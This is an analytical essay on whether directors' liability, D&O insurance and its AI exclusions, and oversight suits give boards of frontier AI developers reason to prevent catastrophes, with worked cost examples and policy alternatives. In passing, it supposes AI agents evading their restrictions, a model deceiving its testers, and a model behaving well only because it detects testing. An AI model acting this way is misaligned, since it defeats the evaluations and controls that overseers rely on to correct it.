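### Ordinary directors and billionaire founders

Companies rarely publish their insurance limits, but the settlements give some idea of them. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million. Massey Energy's directors had $95 million of cover when 29 miners died. A policy of a few hundred million dollars is large even for a very big company.

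The WorldCom case gives a rough idea of how much ordinary outside directors can pay. Ten of the company's outside directors first agreed to pay a combined $18 million. This was about a fifth of their total wealth excluding homes and pensions, which averaged about $9 million each. Directors of leading AI companies today may well be richer, but creditors often cannot reach all of a person's wealth. Texas and Florida, for example, protect homes of almost any value from most creditors.

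Founders can be far richer than ordinary directors. A hypothetical founder who is also a director might have $20 billion, including $18 billion in the developer's stock. If a catastrophe destroyed the company, that stock would become worthless and the founder would have $2 billion left. The table is based on assumptions of $250 million in insurance and ten ordinary directors who can pay $9 million each, and it excludes legal fees.

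| Company's loss | Share covered by insurance | With ten ordinary directors | With the founder as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 50% | 68% | 100% |
| $2 billion | 12.5% | 17% | 100% |
| $300 billion | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.8% |

Any loss above $340 million takes everything the ordinary directors have. They are then judgment-proof, so a much larger disaster costs them nothing more. The founder reaches that point at a little over $2.3 billion. Adding the founder therefore matters a great deal after an incident like the hospital one, but hardly at all after a catastrophe that destroys a $300 billion company.

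The table also assumes that insurers and directors all pay in full, which favors the plaintiff. Insurers might not pay if a court found that directors had deliberately broken the law, and a founder who was not at fault would owe nothing. Even a very rich director who is sued may not pay personally. In the Meta case, Zuckerberg could have paid the entire $8 billion once sought and remained one of the richest people in the world, but the plaintiffs accepted $190 million from insurers rather than risk losing at trial.

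### Insurers and AI

Insurers worry about "silent AI", which is cover for AI risks under policies that neither expressly include nor exclude them. The D&O Diary gives the 2026 derivative suit against Microsoft's directors as an example. A directors' policy would not normally cover copyright infringement, but it might cover a claim that directors breached their duties by allowing it. Similarly, a suit over a model that helped terrorists could turn a disaster the insurer never considered into a directors' liability claim.

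Some insurers have written exclusions for AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted one for directors' policies and some other kinds of cover. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. Its examples include inadequate AI policies or training and breaches of duties concerning the development or containment of AI. This wording would fit almost any oversight claim over catastrophic AI risk.

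The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, an insurance-data company, also released standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Those exclusions are for general liability policies, which protect companies against claims such as bodily injury, and not for directors' policies.

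There appears to be no public count of directors' policies with AI exclusions. Such exclusions are probably still uncommon, because insurers were competing hard for customers in 2026. The D&O Diary expected in July that buyers who disliked an exclusion would go to another insurer, though insurers could impose stricter terms when competition eases. Some insurers are also selling separate AI policies, much as they sold separate cyber policies once they realized that older policies might cover cyberattacks.

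Frontier developers may not have the same choice as other buyers, because a broad AI exclusion would remove nearly everything a directors' policy is for at a company that sells only AI, while at a bank it would remove one kind of claim. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. It also reported that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive insurer. The reporting concerned OpenAI's own liability to outsiders, but Delaware's 2022 law would let a captive protect OpenAI's directors as well.

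### What an exclusion would do to boards

Insurance now largely removes a director's financial reason to care about oversight, and an AI exclusion in her policy would restore it. A director who learned that her $9 million in savings was at risk might well ask whether managers had run the tests they promised. She could lose the money only if she acted in bad faith, so honest attention would protect her from damages.

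Even with that protection, honest directors have to defend themselves if they are sued. A solvent company can pay their lawyers. But if the disaster has bankrupted the company and the directors' insurance excludes AI, even a director who did everything right may have to pay for years of litigation herself. The exclusion would therefore hurt careful directors most after the largest disasters. It would also give directors no extra reason to prevent a $300 billion loss rather than a $1 billion one, since either could cost them everything they own.

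An exclusion might also reduce the number of suits. Law firms that work for a share of the recovery would have less reason to sue directors who could pay only from their savings. The remaining suits might be more likely to go to trial, because there would be no insurance money to settle them. That would produce more rulings on what boards must do about AI, but probably less money for the companies.

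The insurance crisis of the 1980s suggests some directors would leave. Premiums rose sharply, insurers cut coverage limits, and some outside directors resigned. In 1986 Delaware responded by allowing exculpation provisions, which free directors from damages for carelessness. If directors began leaving AI companies, lawmakers might reduce directors' liability again, in which case the exclusion would have made boards less accountable.

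The directors who left would probably be outsiders with other careers and moderate fortunes. Founders would stay, because they want to control their companies. A board might then lose the people best placed to challenge its founder, while the founder's fortune would remain at risk.

A founder might also offer to cover directors in place of an insurer. In 2020, when Tesla found its insurance quotes too expensive, Elon Musk agreed to cover its directors personally for up to $100 million. For the few months this arrangement lasted, the directors relied for protection on the man they were supposed to oversee. If insurers exclude AI-related claims, other founders might offer the same.

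Germany takes a more limited approach. Since 2009, when a German stock corporation insures its managing directors, the policy must require each of them to pay at least 10 percent of any loss, up to a cap no lower than one and a half times their fixed annual pay. Directors can buy separate insurance for that share, which weakens the rule. A similar rule in Delaware, without that loophole, would put some of a director's own money at stake without threatening to ruin her, and would leave the rest of the insurance available to pay the company.

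## Does the threat of liability make boards more careful beforehand?

The threat of damages gives a director very little reason to guard against an AI catastrophe, because she would probably pay nothing and could never pay more than she owns. Oversight suits may still make boards more careful by exposing what directors ignored and by changing what their lawyers advise.

### The judgment-proof problem

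People who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, described someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Since he can lose only $30,000, the other $70,000 does not affect his decisions. He may also do dangerous things that he would avoid if he had to pay in full. Shavell also imagined an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

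In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of precautions, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* is the loss from an accident. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L* is as small as possible. A risk-neutral company that must pay for any accident but has assets of only *y*, less than *L*, will instead minimize *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough, it takes none.

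Suppose a precaution costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. The precaution saves society an expected $500 million a year. A developer with $300 billion to lose saves only an expected $150 million, so it will not buy the precaution.

Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing if an accident happens. Avoiding all liability can make that care worthwhile even for a company that could not pay for the accident. Directors can similarly avoid oversight liability by meeting a standard, but that standard requires only an honest effort at monitoring, which a director can make while the company still runs an enormous risk.

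### Two hundred dollars a year

A director's expected personal cost is the chance of a catastrophe, times the chance that she would then have to pay personally, times the uninsured amount she could pay.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's models have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. If that happens, a director has a 1 percent chance of being held personally liable, and creditors could reach $20 million of her wealth. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, while the director's expected cost is 0.001 × 0.01 × $20 million, or $200. If she values her time at $1,000 an hour, it is worth spending at most twelve minutes a year to eliminate her risk of liability.

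Suppose releasing a model a few months early would raise the company's value by 0.5 percent. A director with $4 million of its stock would gain $20,000, a hundred times her expected cost. The table shows the same comparison under different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Director's expected yearly cost | Gain from early release |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $20,000 |
| Harm of $10 trillion | $200 | $20,000 |
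| 1% yearly chance of catastrophe | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 50% chance of personal liability | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 1% chance of catastrophe and 50% chance of liability | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Founder with $2 billion of reachable wealth and $18 billion of stock | $20,000 | $90 million |
| The same founder with a 50% chance of liability | $1 million | $90 million |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse does not change the director's cost. Her cost exceeds her gain only if a catastrophe is fairly likely and she would probably have to pay for it. Even that comparison overstates how much liability would deter her, because it assumes that a later release would remove the whole yearly risk. A smaller gain could also reverse the result. If an early release were worth only $100 to her, a $200 cost would be enough to stop it.

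A director who has read that the company is breaking a safety law and has done nothing could plausibly face a 50 percent chance of liability. But she can bring that chance close to zero by having the company obey the law, whether or not that makes a catastrophe much less likely.

The director has stronger reasons than a lawsuit to worry about a catastrophe. She holds $4 million of stock, and if a catastrophe would wipe it out, her expected loss is $4,000 a year, twenty times her expected liability. If the catastrophe threatened most of humanity, she would also fear for her own life and her family's.

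### Embarrassment, lawyers and insurers

Shapira (2021), in *A New Caremark Era*, accepts that directors practically never pay out of their own pockets, but argues that suits deter them in other ways, including through the legal advice they receive. After each of the Delaware rulings that revived oversight claims in 2019 and 2020, large law firms urged their clients to review compliance regularly and keep proper records. A partner at Ropes & Gray told Shapira that directors used to leave record-keeping to the lawyers but now ask about it themselves. Her account is weak evidence of a general change, but such advice can influence even boards that have never been sued.

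Insurance also does not spare directors days of questioning under oath or public criticism by a judge. Blue Bell contained much of the bad publicity after its listeria outbreak, and by 2016 it was again the fifth-largest ice cream maker in the United States. Press coverage then became harsher when the oversight suit revealed how little the company's board had discussed food safety. Facebook promised to take privacy seriously after news broke in 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested its users' data, but stockholders' demands for internal records brought the scandal back into the news.

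Both examples show that litigation can change what journalists write, but neither shows that customers leave. Facebook's revenue, for instance, rose by more than 25% in 2019. Frontier AI developers may lose customers more easily, because businesses can often switch to another company's model.

Litigation can also help customers compare companies. When regulators accuse a whole industry, customers have no better company to switch to. Shapira (2025) notes in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that Delaware's opioid rulings compared Walmart and AmerisourceBergen unfavorably with other distributors. A ruling that one AI developer had ignored test results that its rivals acted on could hurt that developer in a similar way. However, Shapira's 2021 argument relied partly on stockholders' ability to obtain directors' emails, and Delaware has since limited their access to such records.

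These costs can be much larger than the director's $200. Suppose she faces a 5 percent chance each year of a smaller incident, followed by litigation and bad press that she would pay $500,000 to avoid. Her expected cost is $25,000 a year, which is more than her gain from the early release. But nearly all of that cost comes from smaller incidents, so it will make a catastrophe less likely only if the same precautions prevent both.

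Insurers can put some pressure on boards when a company renews its directors' liability insurance. They can ask whether the board has a safety committee and how often the board sees test results. They will find it much harder to judge whether the tests would detect a dangerous model, so they may reward precautions that are easy to describe on a form.

### Making directors find out

Courts may influence catastrophic risk most by requiring directors to obtain information. Arlen's *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* (2023) argues that the original 1996 duty failed because it let directors choose what they heard about. Even directors who are loyal to the company may prefer not to know about violations, because breaking the law can be profitable, compliance is costly, and directors have to stop any violation they learn of. Chancellor Allen, who wrote the 1996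 opinion, had assumed that directors acting in good faith would try to make their companies obey the law.

Under the original duty, a board could study policies and staff training without asking whether anyone was breaking the rules. Arlen wants directors to receive reports of suspected violations and of weaknesses in the company's controls, because these are the best single sign of whether the controls work. She also wants directors to oversee serious investigations themselves, since managers may have profited from the misconduct or may fear losing their jobs.

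These stronger duties would cover laws in which the company or society has a special interest. Arlen would infer society's interest from the danger of injury or death and from whether the law imposes close supervision or a duty to report violations. California's SB 53 appears to qualify because it concerns mass deaths and requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

The board of a frontier developer might hear every quarter that 98 percent of employees have finished their safety training. Under Arlen's approach, it would also hear that two agents had evaded their restrictions in the past month and that engineers did not know how they had done it. Some directors would respond because they were worried, even if they never thought about a lawsuit.

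### Evidence from states that made suits harder

Economists have tried to measure the effect of derivative suits by studying states that made them harder to bring. From 1989 to 2005, 23 states adopted "universal demand" laws, which require stockholders to ask the board to sue before suing on the company's behalf, even when asking would be futile. Because states acted in different years, researchers can compare companies incorporated in a state that had just changed its law with those incorporated elsewhere, before and after the change. If the threat of suits makes boards more careful, companies should behave worse after the change.

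Some results fit that prediction. Yang, in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Default Risk*, found that companies' expected risk of default rose after the laws passed, especially for those short of money. Directors and officers also timed sales of their own shares more profitably. In the month after a sale, they avoided an additional loss of about 2.6 percent compared with insiders at companies the laws did not affect.

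Other results suggest that the threat of suits had held companies back. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* reports that companies invested more in research and produced more valuable patents after the laws took effect. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2017), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies also disclosed significantly more to the public.

All of these findings depend on the laws having reduced the threat of suits, which is disputed. Some researchers estimated that a company's yearly chance of a derivative suit fell by as much as half. But *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* (Toynbee 2021) describes a study that found no significant effect on suits against American public companies between 1996 and 2015. Such suits were rare in the adopting states before and after the laws passed, and differences between states seemed to reflect trends that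 had already begun. Toynbee and her three colleagues also tested four kinds of corporate behavior, including accounting and executive pay, and found that small changes to the statistical model could make the results appear or disappear.

Managers could have changed their behavior because they *believed* that suits had become less likely. But states usually adopted universal demand laws as part of a wider revision of their corporate statutes, so other changes might explain some of the results. Delaware, where most of the leading AI developers are incorporated, never adopted such a law.

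Nevada provides a different test because in 2001 it limited directors' liability to breaches involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found in 2014 that companies incorporated there were 30 to 40 percent more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. But companies choose where to incorporate, and those with something to hide may have chosen Nevada. Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust instead examined the 2001 change and found that Nevada companies lost value compared with others. However, the change mostly removed liability for misconduct less deliberate than an oversight claim has to prove.

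The effect of the 2019 Blue Bell ruling is harder to isolate because it applied to every Delaware company at once and the pandemic began within a year. Shapira wrote in 2025 that boards were paying more attention to compliance than ever and documenting it meticulously. He also noted that the successful suits since 2019 had concerned conduct dating back to the early 2010s, so they were not yet evidence of how boards had responded to the ruling.

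No such study could measure the effect on catastrophes directly. If 100 companies each had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing one, researchers would expect one catastrophe every ten years. If liability halved the risk, they would expect one every twenty years, a difference nobody could reliably detect within a director's career. Researchers would have to study signs of caution instead, such as delayed releases or spending on safety tests. The default study comes closest to the subject, but a company can become less likely to go bankrupt while still endangering everyone else.

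### Could the threat make boards worse?

A board worried about lawsuits might improve its records instead of the company's safety. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". Shapira replies that a board has to discuss a subject in order to document it, and that the need for records moves information up through the company. This argument is convincing when the problem is simple neglect, the main complaint about Blue Bell's board, but less convincing when a board receives a polished safety report every month and nobody asks what it leaves out.

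Employees might also avoid putting warnings in writing. A safety researcher who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers could call her manager instead of sending a memo that might later appear in court. Bourveau and colleagues found that companies disclosed more once suits became harder to bring, which gives this worry some support, although the finding concerns public statements, not internal memos. Delaware courts partly offset the incentive by counting missing records against directors, but that does little to change the researcher's incentive, because she may care more about her job than about her directors' legal position.

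Suits can also discourage boards from fixing what went wrong. Shapira points out that the court in the first Boeing case treated the board's new safety committee as a sign that the board had not monitored safety before. Walmart's promise to revise its opioid controls similarly counted against its directors. Shapira fears that companies will offer regulators more money, which stockholders pay, to avoid promising changes that could later embarrass directors. American courts generally do not let injured people use later repairs to prove negligence, largely because doing so could discourage repairs. Delaware judges could adopt a similar rule for oversight claims. An AI developer should be able to tighten its controls the day after a dangerous incident without worrying that a court will treat the change as evidence of earlier failure.

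The threat of liability could also make companies too cautious. The patent study suggests that suits may discourage valuable research, and Shapira thinks the revival of oversight claims has increased the risk of hindsight bias among judges. Fried and Reiter raise a related concern, reported in the trade publication Governance Intelligence. They see a deep tension at OpenAI and Anthropic between investors seeking profit and directors charged with protecting humanity, and they think critics have worried too much about such boards drifting toward profit and too little about them drifting away from it.

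Doing less research can be beneficial when the research is dangerous. Delaying a frontier model by a month could postpone a medical discovery, but it could also give testers time to find a serious flaw. A director whose expected liability for a catastrophe is $200 a year is unlikely to be too cautious about catastrophes, and is more likely to demand too many legal reviews of copyright.

### Tallarita's critique

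The law professor Roberto Tallarita doubts that corporate governance of any kind can handle the risk of an AI catastrophe. He argued this in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023, just after OpenAI's nonprofit board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within a week. The board had a duty to put humanity's interests before investors' profits, and investors had no formal power to overrule it. They still got their way, because Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. In a review for Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, Matteo Gatti explains Tallarita's point that by hiring them, Microsoft would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

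Tallarita thinks a stricter legal structure would not solve the problem, because a company that could never put profit first would struggle to raise money, and less scrupulous rivals would outspend it. Companies with a social purpose tend to abandon it, which economists call "amoral drift". Tallarita, quoted in Board Agenda, says no corporate planner has yet designed a reliable way to prevent this.

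Tallarita also argues that contracts cannot anticipate everything, so corporate law gives someone the right to decide what to do when the unexpected happens. That right is useless if nobody can control an AI system or switch it off. He concludes that corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" and recommends legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

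Boards make their most important decisions before a catastrophe, when they can still delay a model or order more tests. The argument about control is right about the moment of catastrophe, but Tallarita accepts that good governance can help during this period. He suggests choosing directors who see the risks differently from the company's own developers, rewarding directors for the time they put in and for open discussion, and finding ways to make safety profitable. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which shows that a developer will sometimes give up a launch, at least for a while.

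At $200 a year, the threat of oversight liability is too small to outweigh the profit motive, so it does not overcome Tallarita's objection about profit. A large enough threat could, because oversight liability threatens directors personally instead of relying on them to ignore their investors. Gatti lists bolder changes that planners could try, such as letting stakeholders bring derivative suits or narrowing exculpation. These could make liability more likely, but they would not increase what a director is able to pay.

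### What would act on the risk earlier?

Under a licensing system, a regulator could refuse to let a company train or release a model until it had passed certain tests. This would not depend on anyone's ability to pay for harm afterwards. Aviation already works roughly this way. Kierans and colleagues describe standards that require developers of aircraft software to document their work in enough detail for the authorities to audit it. Strine, the former chief justice who wrote the Blue Bell opinion, similarly stresses the lasting importance of outside regulation of companies' use of AI (Strine 2025). Shavell identified two weaknesses in regulation. It depends on the regulator's knowledge, which may lag well behind the developers'. And a company that follows the rules does not have to pay for any harm that still occurs, so it may still build too many dangerous models.

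Mandatory insurance would make developers pay for some of that danger every year. In the $1 trillion example, full coverage would cost about $1 billion a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. But no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. If the law required $10 billion of coverage, the fair premium for this risk would be only $10 million a year, or 1 percent of the expected annual harm.

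Insurance can also reduce care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that compulsory coverage tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken them when insurers cannot. An insurer can check whether a developer has locked its server rooms, but it may not be able to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

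Penalties for near misses would make developers pay while they still had money. Suppose serious near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, so that the developer in the example has a 10 percent chance of a near miss each year. A $10 billion penalty for each near miss would cost it an expected $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm to society. Penalties could also apply to directors. A director who lost $100,000 of her stock awards after each near miss would lose an expected $10,000 a year, fifty times her expected liability for the catastrophe.

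The main danger is that companies would hide their near misses. American aviation regulators partly avoid this by waiving penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI regulator could similarly charge developers much less for incidents they report themselves, and punish concealment severely.

Gabriel Weil's proposal to add punitive damages after smaller incidents uses similar arithmetic but requires an actual injury. Injured people would have a strong reason to investigate, and no regulator would have to act first. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. The U.S. Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, so punitive damages for an incident that did $50 million of harm would usually have to be less than $500 million.

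Penalties for near misses would also make oversight suits more useful. A large fine would be a clear loss to the company and evidence that it had broken the law, and it would come while the company was still solvent. A stockholder could then sue the directors for ignoring a danger that had not yet killed anyone.
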